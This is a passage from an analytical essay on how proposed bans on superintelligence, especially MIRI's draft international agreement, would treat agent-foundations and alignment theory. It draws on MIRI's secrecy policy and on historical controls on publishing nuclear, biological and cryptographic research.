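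MIRI's public work from the same period has lasted longer. In 2020 MIRI named Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism as the most interesting of that work. Most models of agency start by assuming an agent, an environment, and a fixed channel between them. A Cartesian frame is more like a table in which each row is something the agent could do, each column is a way the rest of the world could be, and each cell is the result. People can draw several tables for one situation, for example one that treats a whole company as the agent and another that treats a single department as the agent, and study how the tables are related. Garrabrant used these relationships to define when one agent is part of another.

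Kosoy and Pathak have since developed their fast algorithm within infra-Bayesianism. Meulemans and colleagues at Google used reflective oracles, which Fallenstein and colleagues had published before the policy, in their theory of embedded agents. Because these ideas were public, other people could test and extend them, but a violator of the ban could also use them. They are only loosely comparable to the 2017 programme, because MIRI chose what to publish and may have released the ideas that were easiest to explain or seemed safest.

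MIRI did not return to private research on the same scale. In 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and had found politicians and the public more receptive to its warnings than it expected. It planned to continue some research and explain the results better. By the end of 2025 it described its in-house alignment work as small.

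During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, its first in six years, a potential donor asked for a list of its outputs and budgets over several years. For projects too dangerous to describe, the donor suggested giving at least the hours of work, the general type of project, and whether it was ongoing. Duncan Sabien, who worked for MIRI, answered that people overestimated how much MIRI had withheld for fear of speeding up AI. He confirmed that this fear was behind the closed-by-default policy, but said MIRI also avoided publishing complete lists because it wanted the freedom to try unusual projects without justifying each one in detail. He said donors who wanted to buy a specific, known product should give MIRI less.

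Sabien's reply is candid about what MIRI wants from donors, but it doesn't resolve the complaint. The donor had asked for a way to judge past work, and disclosing hours and project types would have revealed very little to a violator of the ban. The campaign raised about $1.8 million plus $1.6 million in matching funds, short of its $6 million target, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). By then MIRI was mainly asking for money for policy and publicity, so the shortfall is weak evidence about how much MIRI loses in donations by keeping research private.

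### Secrecy between colleagues

The most detailed criticism came from Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher who joined in 2015 and contributed to logical induction. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she wrote that MIRI became very secretive in 2017, when its leaders came to expect powerful AI sooner. Many of her colleagues began secret projects, and she learned almost nothing about them. MIRI told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, because anyone with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. They were to talk instead to an executive, who would connect people with similar interests. She also recalled pressure not to publish a blog post estimating when advanced AI would arrive, on the grounds that discussing the subject openly could make it arrive sooner.

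Taylor left before Soares announced the 2018 rule, and MIRI may have changed its habits by then. Soares claimed that secrecy would let researchers share ideas freely inside MIRI and worry about safety only before a wider release. If Taylor's account is accurate, the earlier arrangement gave researchers little of that freedom, because they could not ask what their colleagues were working on.

Readers of her post argued about whether such barriers made sense. One thought it absurd to hide ideas from colleagues MIRI had hired because they understood the danger. Another replied that armies and intelligence agencies share secrets only with those who need them, because every trusted person has a small chance of leaking. That is a good argument for protecting a known secret, such as a weapon design, but a weaker one for early theory, where nobody yet knows which ideas belong together and two researchers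 may find out through a chance conversation.

In a second post, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), Taylor argued that MIRI put secrecy ahead of reasonable progress. She thought this was a losing strategy for an organization that hoped to understand alignment before others built dangerous AI. More fundamentally, she objected that MIRI asked staff and donors to accept extraordinary claims about its importance while withholding the evidence for those claims and for the need for secrecy, so people had to take its leaders' word on both. Taylor had a psychotic episode in October 2017 and counts the secrecy among several causes. A psychiatrist who commented on her first post blamed a social circle outside MIRI, but Taylor disputed this.

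Soares replied that he believed Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them, but that he felt misunderstood on some points. His example concerned a plan for using advanced AI, and he did not contest her description of the rules about secret projects. He said that he and Taylor had often misunderstood each other before she left. His reply therefore broadly supports her account, but he did not answer her objection that nobody outside the leadership could tell whether the secrecy was justified.

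### Whether the hidden results were dangerous

MIRI appears to have released very little of what it withheld. It did not mention Soares's promised paper on tiling agents when it listed its public work in 2020, and no such paper seems to have come out since. It has published no technical description of the 2017 programme. Taylor recalled that MIRI also withheld some mathematics about extortion and about agents that commit in advance to a course of action, and that it gave a mostly vague explanation of the danger.

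The people who know the results have only hinted at them. In the 2025 discussion Sabien, speaking for himself, wrote that one ambitious research effort had been "absolutely the right bet" but had produced essentially nothing. He dated it to 2020 and 2021, so he may have meant the last phase of the 2017 programme or a later effort. In another LessWrong discussion Soares said some of his ideas might speed up AI if he worked on them, but he was not confident that any would work, since most ideas don't.

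Taylor remembered a stronger claim, that Soares told her the pieces needed to build general AI were probably already public. She recalled that he encouraged her to work out how to combine them but would not give hints because hints would be dangerous. Soares later said that he had not meant to call this likely, and had not expected either of them to produce a working design. Taylor concluded that MIRI's leaders never had a working design. She pointed out that people can prove they have secret knowledge without revealing it, as fifteenth- and sixteenth-century mathematicians did by winning public contests with private methods. MIRI's leaders had offered no comparable proof.

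That is a reasonable argument against a finished method, which its owner could demonstrate. It has less force against an early theoretical clue, because there would be nothing to demonstrate yet. A public demonstration could itself be an idea hazard.

The programme's results could still be harmful even though it failed. MIRI wanted an optimization method that was both powerful and transparent. A powerful but opaque method would have failed by that standard and still been useful to someone who only wanted a capable agent. However, developers of leading models still rely on gradient descent eight years later, so if MIRI did come close to an alternative, nobody else seems to have followed.

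Secrecy under a ban would face problems that MIRI's policy did not. A violator short of chips might want the ideas more than lawful AI companies did, and could try to steal them or bribe someone who knew them. Not publishing offers little protection against that. MIRI's researchers had also chosen to work there, and anyone who disliked the policy could leave and do theory openly elsewhere. A legal requirement would bind every theorist in the countries that adopted it, including those who think the danger is imaginary.

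## Whether draft bans on superintelligence would cover alignment theory

MIRI has also written the most detailed proposal for binding AI researchers by law. Scher and colleagues on its Technical Governance Team published a draft international agreement in November 2025 and a shorter conference version in July 2026. Two of the draft's fifteen articles cover research. Article VIII defines the research that governments would monitor or ban, and Article IX describes how they would check that people complied.

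### Superintelligence and general agents

The draft prohibits artificial superintelligence, which it defines as any AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This definition excludes a general agent that could run a company as well as a person can, so the draft prohibits less than a ban on general agents would. However, Scher and colleagues want to stop progress before anyone builds human-level AI that could automate AI research, and some of their rules apply to AI well below superintelligence. For example, the draft treats any unauthorized development that exceeds its training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

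The draft's definition does not mention autonomy, one of the three properties in Aguirre's definition. Someone could turn a permitted model into an agent by running it in a simple loop, without further training. The draft's list of methods for creating frontier models leaves out techniques that don't change a trained model, such as prompting, but its commentary counts better algorithms for running models as progress that the agreement must stop. A ban on general agents would need a clearer rule.

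The obvious fix is to replace "superintelligence" with "general agents" in the research clauses. This would affect theorists more than it might seem, because few results in agent foundations concern how to surpass human ability, but nearly all concern how agents reason, decide or plan.

### What Article VIII restricts

Article VIII restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or undermine verification of the agreement. The draft does not define "materially". The test depends on a project's effects, so a theorist who cares only about safety could still fail it. In defending the article, Scher and colleagues instead describe it as a way to stop "the narrow set of research aimed at this goal", which would be a test of purpose. Alignment theory would pass that test because it is not aimed at building superintelligence as soon as possible, but the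 article as written may still restrict it.

The article lists four kinds of Restricted Research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities or dramatically cut the computation it needs
- methods for training AI outside monitored facilities or for evading the training limits
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

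The list is not exhaustive, so a project could be restricted without appearing on it. The article also covers AI paradigms other than machine learning. The commentary is milder on this point, and describes keeping open the option of restricting another paradigm if it seems likely to lead to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues worry that a law against machine learning alone would encourage people to invent kinds of AI that it doesn't cover. A new paradigm could come out of agent foundations, although agent foundations is not itself a paradigm for building AI.

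A Research Controls division, part of the agreement's international technical body, would classify all Restricted Research as Controlled or Banned. Controlled Research could continue, but governments would have to monitor it and make it available to the division for review. Banned Research would be illegal. The draft gives no criteria for choosing between the two categories. It also does not specify whether the division must review Controlled Research before publication, and nothing in the article forbids publishing it.

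Governments must not assist, encourage or share Banned Research, for example by funding, supervising, teaching or publishing it. The clause applies to governments, but under the commentary each one is responsible for preventing these activities, even when a project is split between countries. A lecturer who taught a banned method would therefore probably be breaking national law. This would severely restrict theorists, who mostly publish results, teach them and build on them.

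The division could also redraw the boundaries in response to new information or a request from a researcher, an organization or a government. If delay posed a security risk, the head of the technical body could change them immediately. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it, and either country could veto it. A theorist might therefore start a lawful project and learn halfway through that it had become illegal. The theorist could reduce that risk by asking for a ruling in advance, but would have to reveal the idea to get one.

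### How Article IX would monitor theorists

Under Article IX, each country would have a domestic agency keep in touch with people who work near the boundary of Restricted Research and explain the rules to them. The agency would also impose penalties large enough to deter violations and provide a secure way to report and contain accidental discoveries.

The Research Controls division would also develop international checks. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do Restricted Research or who work in neighbouring areas, possibly with an official from the researcher's own country present. The division could track where these people work. It could also place American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organizations, including those whose projects are hard to distinguish from Restricted Research.

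Agent foundations would be easy to monitor in one respect. Its few dozen researchers are mostly known by name, and most of them publish. But the checks suit companies better than individuals. Employment records would reveal little about a theorist who works alone, and an embedded auditor would be a heavy burden on a group as small as Dovetail. The draft also requires medium-sized training runs to use only methods on an approved list. An unfamiliar method in a run would therefore suggest that someone had done forbidden research, but a theorist who trains nothing would leave no such evidence.

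The channel for reporting accidental discoveries suits theory well, because people often cannot tell where a proof will lead until they have finished it. MIRI's 2018 policy similarly let its researchers discuss an idea privately before anyone decided whether to release it. But under the draft, the report would go to the Research Controls division, and another article requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China unfiltered. The procedure would keep a dangerous theorem from small groups but deliver it to the two states best placed to violate the agreement, since both have the chips and engineers to turn it into a working system.

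### The missing exemption

The draft expressly permits and encourages research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks, as long as it does not advance general capabilities. Alignment theory doesn't fit this description, because it concerns general systems. Yet the conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest for ending the halt include a strong alignment field with years of success and a consensus that its methods work. They also outline how the agreement might develop, with countries using the time it gains to work on alignment and other problems.

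The articles on research and training contain no exemption for alignment theory. The nearest provision lets the technical body make exceptions for "safety evaluations", medical technology and self-driving vehicles, but only for training runs. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement does not mention an exemption either. It ends with the hope that the agreement will give people time for "urgently needed research into the safe design of superhuman minds", a phrase that an official could easily mistake for a description of Restricted Research. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's blog lists posts up to September 2026 on subjects such as training thresholds, covert projects and verifying chip use. Only the description of the post that announced the draft mentions the research restrictions, and no title or description mentions an exemption for alignment theory.

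The draft restricts only research that meets its test, so most agent-foundations research would probably remain legal. But theorists would depend on the judgement of an official who could change the boundary within a day, and the draft does not require the official to give any weight to the benefits of alignment research.

An exemption would be hard to write. One that covered any work described as alignment research would have included reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano developed for safety and OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. Companies would also have a strong incentive to describe their research as alignment. A narrower solution would be to let the division grant exceptions for particular alignment projects, as it could for training runs. It would then need reviewers who understood the theory, and many of the qualified people would be applicants themselves.

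### Four cases

The drafters do not discuss examples from alignment theory, so the classifications below are interpretations of their text.

A proof might show that agents with a certain type of goal will neither resist shutdown nor try to cause it, however well they plan. Such a proof would be unrestricted because it describes how some agents behave and doesn't give anyone a way to make an agent more capable. But if the proof worked by constructing such an agent, and the construction included an efficient planning method, the division could restrict it, even though the theorem was about shutdown.

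The draft bans usually wouldn't restrict impossibility theorems either. For example, someone might prove that no agent with limited memory can learn to act well in every environment of a certain kind. An AI developer might learn from the proof which assumption to drop, but this would rarely be a material advance toward superintelligence.

The answer could be different if the theorem concerned verification. The draft lists measurements of power use among the ways inspectors might check what chips are doing. A proof that such measurements cannot distinguish training a model from running one would help violators hide training, so the division might well restrict it. But inspectors would need the result most, because without it they would keep relying on a check that didn't work.

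A new theory of reasoning under limited computation is the hardest case. Like logical induction, it might give a criterion for good estimates and an algorithm too slow to use. In that form it would not significantly improve any training method, but the article's general test might still cover it if an efficient version seemed likely to follow. Officials would have to predict how the theory would develop, and Soares considered that kind of forecast very hard. They would probably classify it as Controlled, which would let the work continue while they watched for an efficient algorithm.

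The last case is a new optimization method that people can understand, intended to replace gradient descent. This resembles MIRI's own 2017 programme. If the method trained general systems better or much more efficiently, it would be on the list of Restricted Research, and the division would have good reason to ban it. If it were slower than gradient descent, as Soares was willing to accept, it would not be on that list, but it might well be Controlled because it would still be a broadly applicable way to produce capable systems, possibly in a new paradigm. Developers also could not use it in a training run above 10^22 FLOP until the technical body added it to the approved list.

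MIRI's draft could therefore have restricted MIRI's most ambitious research. If the division had classified the programme as Controlled, MIRI would have had to show unpublished results to American and Chinese officials.

These answers depend heavily on the wording. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, has another version of *Article VIII* that restricts any improvement, however small, in the capabilities of frontier models or the efficiency of AI development. It also restricts all research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning and has no clause permitting work on specific applications. Agent foundations mostly studies agents in general instead of trained networks, so an official could plausibly treat much of the field as research into another paradigm. The table compares the two versions with the November draft reworded to refer to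 general agents instead of superintelligence.

| Result | November 2025 draft | Version on the book's website | November draft, reworded for general agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that some agents accept shutdown | Unrestricted | Restricted if it counts as another paradigm | Unrestricted unless it includes a usable design |
| Impossibility theorem | Unrestricted unless it weakens verification | Restricted if it counts as another paradigm | Unrestricted unless it weakens verification or points to a better design |
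| Theory of reasoning under limited computation | Possibly Controlled | Probably Restricted | Probably Controlled |
| Transparent optimization method | Controlled, or Banned if efficient | Restricted | Controlled or Banned |

### Research clauses in other proposals

Other plans mostly regulate AI systems, not research. Aguirre relies on caps on computation, licensing and strict liability, none of which would apply to a theorist who publishes a proof and trains nothing. His plan therefore restricts theorists much less, but it also requires lowering the caps whenever better algorithms appear.

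Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that by September 2026 there were bills to ban superintelligence in both the United States and the United Kingdom. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar sponsored the American bill. Their summary of it, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any AI that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A ban using this definition would be much closer to a ban on general agents than one using MIRI's. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. People who tried to violate or get around the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years.

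The summary mentions no restriction on research or publication. The bill would forbid people to "develop or deploy" superintelligence, and proving a theorem about agents is not developing one in the ordinary sense of the word. A theorist who knowingly helped a violator might still be liable, given the penalties for attempts. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Several employees of AI companies supported it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI.

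Some drafts cover algorithms in more detail. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* defines an "algorithmic improvement" as any advance in AI techniques that leads to better capabilities or reduces the computation, data, time or cost of developing advanced AI. The definition sets no minimum size for the advance and no time limit for its benefits to appear, so any rule that used it could apply to a theory whose first practical benefit came twenty years after publication.

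The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes nearly the opposite of MIRI's approach. Its Plan A would allow AI development to continue slowly under an agreement between the United States and China. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to Plan A, recommends making nearly all AI research public, including algorithms and code, while keeping trained models secure. The two governments could then see what others were doing and agree to prohibit whatever they considered too dangerous.

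Its authors accept that this would help secret projects. They roughly estimate that 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak under full transparency, compared with 14 percent if researchers had to stay inside secure data centres and could not communicate with anyone outside. They prefer transparency because they fear bad regulation more than secret projects and it would give many more alignment researchers access to the latest models and evidence. They would limit the damage from leaks mainly by slowing the discovery of new algorithms.

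Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports the idea with its author's experience at METR, where the author had recently led an assessment of the risk that AI companies lose control of their systems. METR had to justify each piece of information it wanted to make public, so it could not ask the open-ended questions that might have revealed unexpected dangers. The author concedes that under full transparency, companies would lose much of their most valuable intellectual property and the United States would lose much of its lead over China.

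Plan A handles the transparent optimization method better than MIRI's draft does. Regulators would ask whether a line of research would help alignment enough to justify its effect on capabilities, and the plan's examples include new network designs that learn from less data but are also easier to interpret. Article VIII of MIRI's draft considers only the effect on capabilities and verification. But Plan A reveals research before prohibiting it, which does little good when the idea itself is dangerous, because violators would still know a theorem after governments had ordered companies to stop using the algorithms based on it. Plan A also assumes that lawful developers stay ahead of secret projects, whereas under the ban only violators would make any progress toward a general agent.

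### Objections to restricting research

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that a halt cannot work without such restrictions, because better algorithms would gradually make a limit on computation useless. They hope the restrictions will have almost no effect outside AI, even if they must be fairly broad within it.

That argument is strong for training methods, which have produced large and measurable savings in computation, but weaker for agent foundations, which has no comparable record. It is also doubtful that restrictions on agent foundations would spare other fields, because the theory overlaps with logic, economics, philosophy and theoretical computer science. A logician who proved something about programs that reason about themselves might not know that the result concerned AI.

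Another objection is that the agreement would give governments dangerous powers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that authoritarian governments could misuse some of its provisions, including the tracking of researchers. They answer that an unrestricted race would be worse, because as few as one to ten people might end up in control of superintelligence. They suggest limiting the danger through narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries. This is a reasonable case for having the agreement rather than none, but it does not show that monitoring theorists adds enough protection, compared with the same agreement without its restrictions on theory, to justify the intrusion.

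Critics also say that no government could enforce such a ban. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier version of the draft, Scher (2025) called the idea "only a little crazy", since governments already restrict some nuclear, biological and cryptographic research. He admitted that courts have not settled whether the American constitution permits such limits. According to the draft's commentary, most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so a ban could do a lot of good even if it missed some violators. That is probably true of agent foundations, where many researchers already believe general agents are dangerous.

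Verification worried him more, and he called it one of the plan's weak points. He described the proposed checks as a "kitchen sink approach", trying many methods and hoping that they work together. He took some comfort from there being only one or two thousand top AI researchers, by his estimate, but this would help only as long as humans did most of the research. AI systems can now prove difficult theorems, so inspectors could interview every known theorist and still miss a violator who had used a model to do the mathematics.

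## Legal controls on publishing science and how they worked

The research clauses in MIRI's draft would be new to AI, but scientists and governments have tried to keep dangerous findings out of print since the 1930s. Most of the well-documented cases are American. The controls range in strictness from agreements between scientists, which carried no penalty, to a law that makes certain information secret from the moment someone thinks of it.

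### Voluntary restraint in nuclear physics

In January 1939 physicists in the United States learned that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. If each split released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split more nuclei, and the chain reaction might power a reactor or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had worried about chain reactions since 1933, wanted his colleagues to stop publishing on the subject, as the historian Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976).

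Under Szilard's plan, authors would still send papers to journals, so that they could prove who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered "Nuts!" but then agreed to follow the majority and held back his group's paper. Leading British physicists supported the plan, as did the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly every important American physics paper.

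Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused to join the secrecy pact. Szilard had written to him in February 1939, promising a cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons. When a cable did arrive, they replied that it was too late, because an American news service had already reported similar work. The report had confused two kinds of neutron. The French also believed in open science, doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, and feared losing funding for nuclear power if others published first. In April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and Weart credits it with prompting official research programmes in Britain and Germany.

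Restraint worked better a year later. Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the figure, but a senior colleague persuaded him to do so. German physicists later got the wrong figure for carbon and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never obtained enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

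The physicist Gregory Breit then set up a committee to which authors and editors sent papers on fission before printing. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's official account, dates Breit's proposal to April 1940, while Weart puts it around the beginning of June. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, with no government involvement. Physicists who would have refused six months earlier accepted it because the German army was overrunning France. The withheld papers appeared in 1946, according to APS News (2024).

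The sudden halt in publication was also a clue to the secret work. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak had reported that uranium occasionally splits by itself. When Flerov looked for foreign responses in early 1942, he found that the leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. According to an account quoted by the science bookseller Ptak, the lack of an American response also helped convince the Soviets of this. Soviet spies were reporting on the bomb as well, so Flerov's letter was only one cause of the Soviet programme.

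The few dozen theorists of agency could easily copy this arrangement, but they would immediately face one of Szilard's problems, which is that young researchers need publications to make their names. Szilard suggested paying young physicists extra to stay silent. The physicists had the great advantage of knowing which numbers mattered. Even so, two experts at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium in June 1940 because they had not seen its connection with fission. Agency theorists have no comparable numbers to help them identify dangerous results, and would probably miss such connections more often.

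### Research towards mirror life

Biologists are now attempting restraint at a much earlier stage. Many molecules of life could exist in two mirror-image forms, but organisms mostly use only one. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. According to BBC Science Focus, antibodies, antibiotics and natural predators might not stop it, so it could spread through people, crops and wildlife. Nobody has made one, but Glickstein (*A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, 2026) thinks scientists might be able to within ten to thirty years.

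Scientists largely agree that no one should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would pose no severe risk. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement saying so after a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025. Some of the signatories argue in Think Global Health that self-restraint is not enough and that governments should turn it into lasting policy. The existing sanctions are mostly informal. The Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, for example, refuse to fund work aimed at creating mirror organisms, according to the news site ECOticias.

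They disagree about the steps that lead there. Mirror molecules that cannot reproduce may make good drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly. The hardest case is the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins, and a mirror version could mass-produce mirror proteins for medicine, but it would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. Some scientists consider it a red line, according to the WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). Participants in a National Academies workshop suggested mapping the enabling technologies to find limits that would reduce the danger while protecting useful research. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called for a global forum to clarify such limits.

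Deciding which mirror-cell research to stop is much like deciding which theory to stop under a ban on general agents, since in both cases the dangerous thing does not exist yet and the work that would enable it also has good uses. But biologists can study ordinary bacteria, list the parts a mirror cell would need, and ask which are hardest to make. No such list exists of the theory a general agent would need. A theory of logical counterfactuals might be essential, or builders might never need one.

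### Review before publication

Cryptography, the science of codes, is the closest precedent for reviewing mathematics. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method for two strangers to communicate secretly without first agreeing on a key. It relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, feared that other governments would adopt codes it could not read, notice flaws in their existing codes, or learn how to attack American ones.

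In 1977 an NSA employee, apparently acting on his own, warned the organizers of a conference at Cornell University that papers on cryptography might violate arms export law. The conference went ahead, but professors presented some of their students' papers so that their universities would provide legal backing. The NSA then sought a law to limit publication but failed to get one, according to the Encryption Compendium. Landau points out in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* that until then mathematicians had been free of the controls that physicists and biologists already faced.

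At the NSA's request, the American Council on Education formed the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes how the group considered and rejected compulsory review. Without security clearances, they felt unable to judge how much secrecy the agency needed, and they thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary system.

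In 1981 they recommended a voluntary system. The NSA would consult the professional societies and announce which subjects it wanted to see manuscripts on. Authors could send the agency a manuscript at the same time as they submitted it to a journal. The agency would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes, cuts or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and publishers could ignore the result without penalty.

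By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers in this way. It found security implications in only two and settled both cases with the authors. Cryptographers published fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 was a considerable share. Yet *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) quotes a judgement that the intended participants had "all but officially ignored" the system. The papers may have come mainly from a few cooperative institutions. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), for instance, already sent all its cryptography results to the NSA.

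Neither side liked the arrangement. Many researchers considered it censorship. George Davida, a computer scientist and the only member of the group to dissent, argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real codes, and that voluntary review might lead to compulsory review. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper could slip through while the journal and the agency were reading it, and expected this danger to grow as companies drew more researchers into the field. Because the system gave researchers little reason to take part, it faded as cryptography grew into an industry.

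The government had more influence over people it paid. In 1980 the NSA objected to grant proposals that Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the RSA code, sent to the National Science Foundation. The foundation funded both, but Adleman had to submit any result that might need to be secret to the foundation for review and wait up to sixty days before publishing it. MIT refused those terms for Rivest and negotiated others. A government could attach similar conditions to grants for agent-foundations research, but they would not affect theorists who live on private donations.

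Wallerstein gives three reasons why the system might not suit other fields. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together; the NSA understood the subject and used it daily; and troublesome papers were rare. Agent foundations is about as small, but no agency has comparable expertise in it. An NSA reviewer could compare a manuscript with codes that the agency was using or trying to break. Someone reviewing a theorem about agents would have no general agent to compare it with and would have to guess what others might build from it.

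### Secrecy orders on inventions

Davida had already faced a stricter control. In 1977 a foundation linked to his university applied for a patent on an encryption device he had invented. Six months later the Patent Office sent a letter forbidding him to reveal the device's principles to anyone but federal agents. The penalty for disobeying was a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The letter did not explain the reason for the order, how long it would last, or whether he could appeal. The government withdrew the order in June 1978 after public protests.

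The order was issued under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which applies when someone seeks a patent. If the head of an interested government agency decides that publishing the invention would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must order secrecy and withhold the patent (Federal Register, 2025). The U.S. Code limits each order to a year in peacetime, but the agency can have it renewed indefinitely. The owner may appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

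The latest official count is 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of the 2024 fiscal year, according to Patent Office figures reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The office imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 45 in 2020. *Your patent sucks* (Hansen, 2026), a talk by a patent lawyer, gives a newer total of 6,543. Private inventors received only 76 of the 674 orders imposed from 2020 to 2024. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) noted that the government had not released its current criteria for the orders, so outsiders could not tell exactly which inventions they covered.

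Officials have occasionally applied the Act to mathematics. In the 1980s Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir, working in Israel, found a way for people to prove their identity without revealing any of the secret information the proof relies on. They presented the result at conferences (Landau, *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense*) and applied for an American patent. In January 1987 the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order at the US Army's request, although scientists in several countries already knew the method. It withdrew the order within days.

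A secrecy order could stop the publication of a new AI chip design or an efficient training method if its inventor applied for a patent. It would hardly ever affect agent foundations, because American law does not allow patents on mathematical results as such, and most theorists put their papers online without applying for a patent.

### Export controls

Export law can affect researchers who never seek a patent. Until 1996 the United States treated most encryption products as munitions. Anyone exporting them, or technical data about them, needed a State Department licence. In the early 1980s a wilful violation could bring a $100,000 fine and two years in prison. The definition of technical data was broad. Pierce cites a federal appeals court's observation that it could cover the basic principles of the diesel engine, because people can use them to make military trucks.

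Telling a foreign national something could count as exporting it even inside the United States, so officials applied the export rules to scientific meetings that foreigners might attend, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). In 1980 organizers withdrew invitations to Soviet scientists for a conference on computer memory after the government threatened to use the export rules. Two years later, similar threats led to the removal of more than 100 unclassified papers from a symposium on optical engineering in San Diego.

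Universities objected, and in 1985 President Reagan issued a directive that fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security required control, the government was to classify the work. Present export rules follow the same principle by exempting research in science, engineering or mathematics that researchers intend to publish and have not agreed to keep secret. Commercial encryption moved to the Commerce Department's more lenient rules at the end of 1996, and the government relaxed those rules again in 2000. The department still treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country as an export. Wilful violations can now lead to twenty years in prison.

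Almost all published work in agent foundations falls under the exemption. If the government added theories of agency to its control list, a theorist who intended to publish a result could still discuss it freely with a foreign colleague, but perversely, one who kept it private for safety, as MIRI did, might need a licence for the same conversation. Export control also poorly suits the purpose of the ban, because it restricts sharing knowledge with foreigners, and a violator of the ban could be an American company.

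### Information that is secret from birth

Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Restricted Data is secret without anyone classifying it, and stays secret until the government declassifies it. Restricted Data includes all information about designing, making or using atomic weapons. Under the usual reading, a private citizen who works out a bomb design without any secret documents may not publish it. A person who discloses Restricted Data can get ten years in prison if they have reason to believe the disclosure will harm the United States or help another country, and life if they intend it to.

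The government tested this power in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how hydrogen bombs work. Morland had pieced the design together from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons factories. Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, stopped publication because he thought the article might help a medium-sized nation develop a hydrogen bomb faster, and that wrongly allowing publication could end in nuclear war. He accepted that a country would also need a large industry to build the bomb.

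Others then published much the same information. After about six months the government asked the court to lift the order, and the magazine printed the article. No higher court ruled on whether Warren was right.

*United States v. The Progressive* comes closest to a legal ruling on a capability hazard. Morland's article supplied an idea and left the engineering to the reader, much as a theorem about agents would. However, Congress could define Restricted Data by its subject, and Judge Warren could identify the weapon the article described. A similar law for "information about the design of general agents" would cover parts of economics, logic and philosophy. Theorists might need security clearances to discuss their own ideas, and foreign researchers would probably lose access to the field.

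### Prior restraint and the Bernstein case

American courts are much more suspicious of orders that prevent publication, called prior restraints, than of penalties imposed afterwards. The First Amendment makes prior restraints very hard to justify. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met its heavy burden of proof. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Warren treated Morland's article differently partly because Congress had passed a law specifically about atomic secrets and no such law covered the Pentagon Papers.

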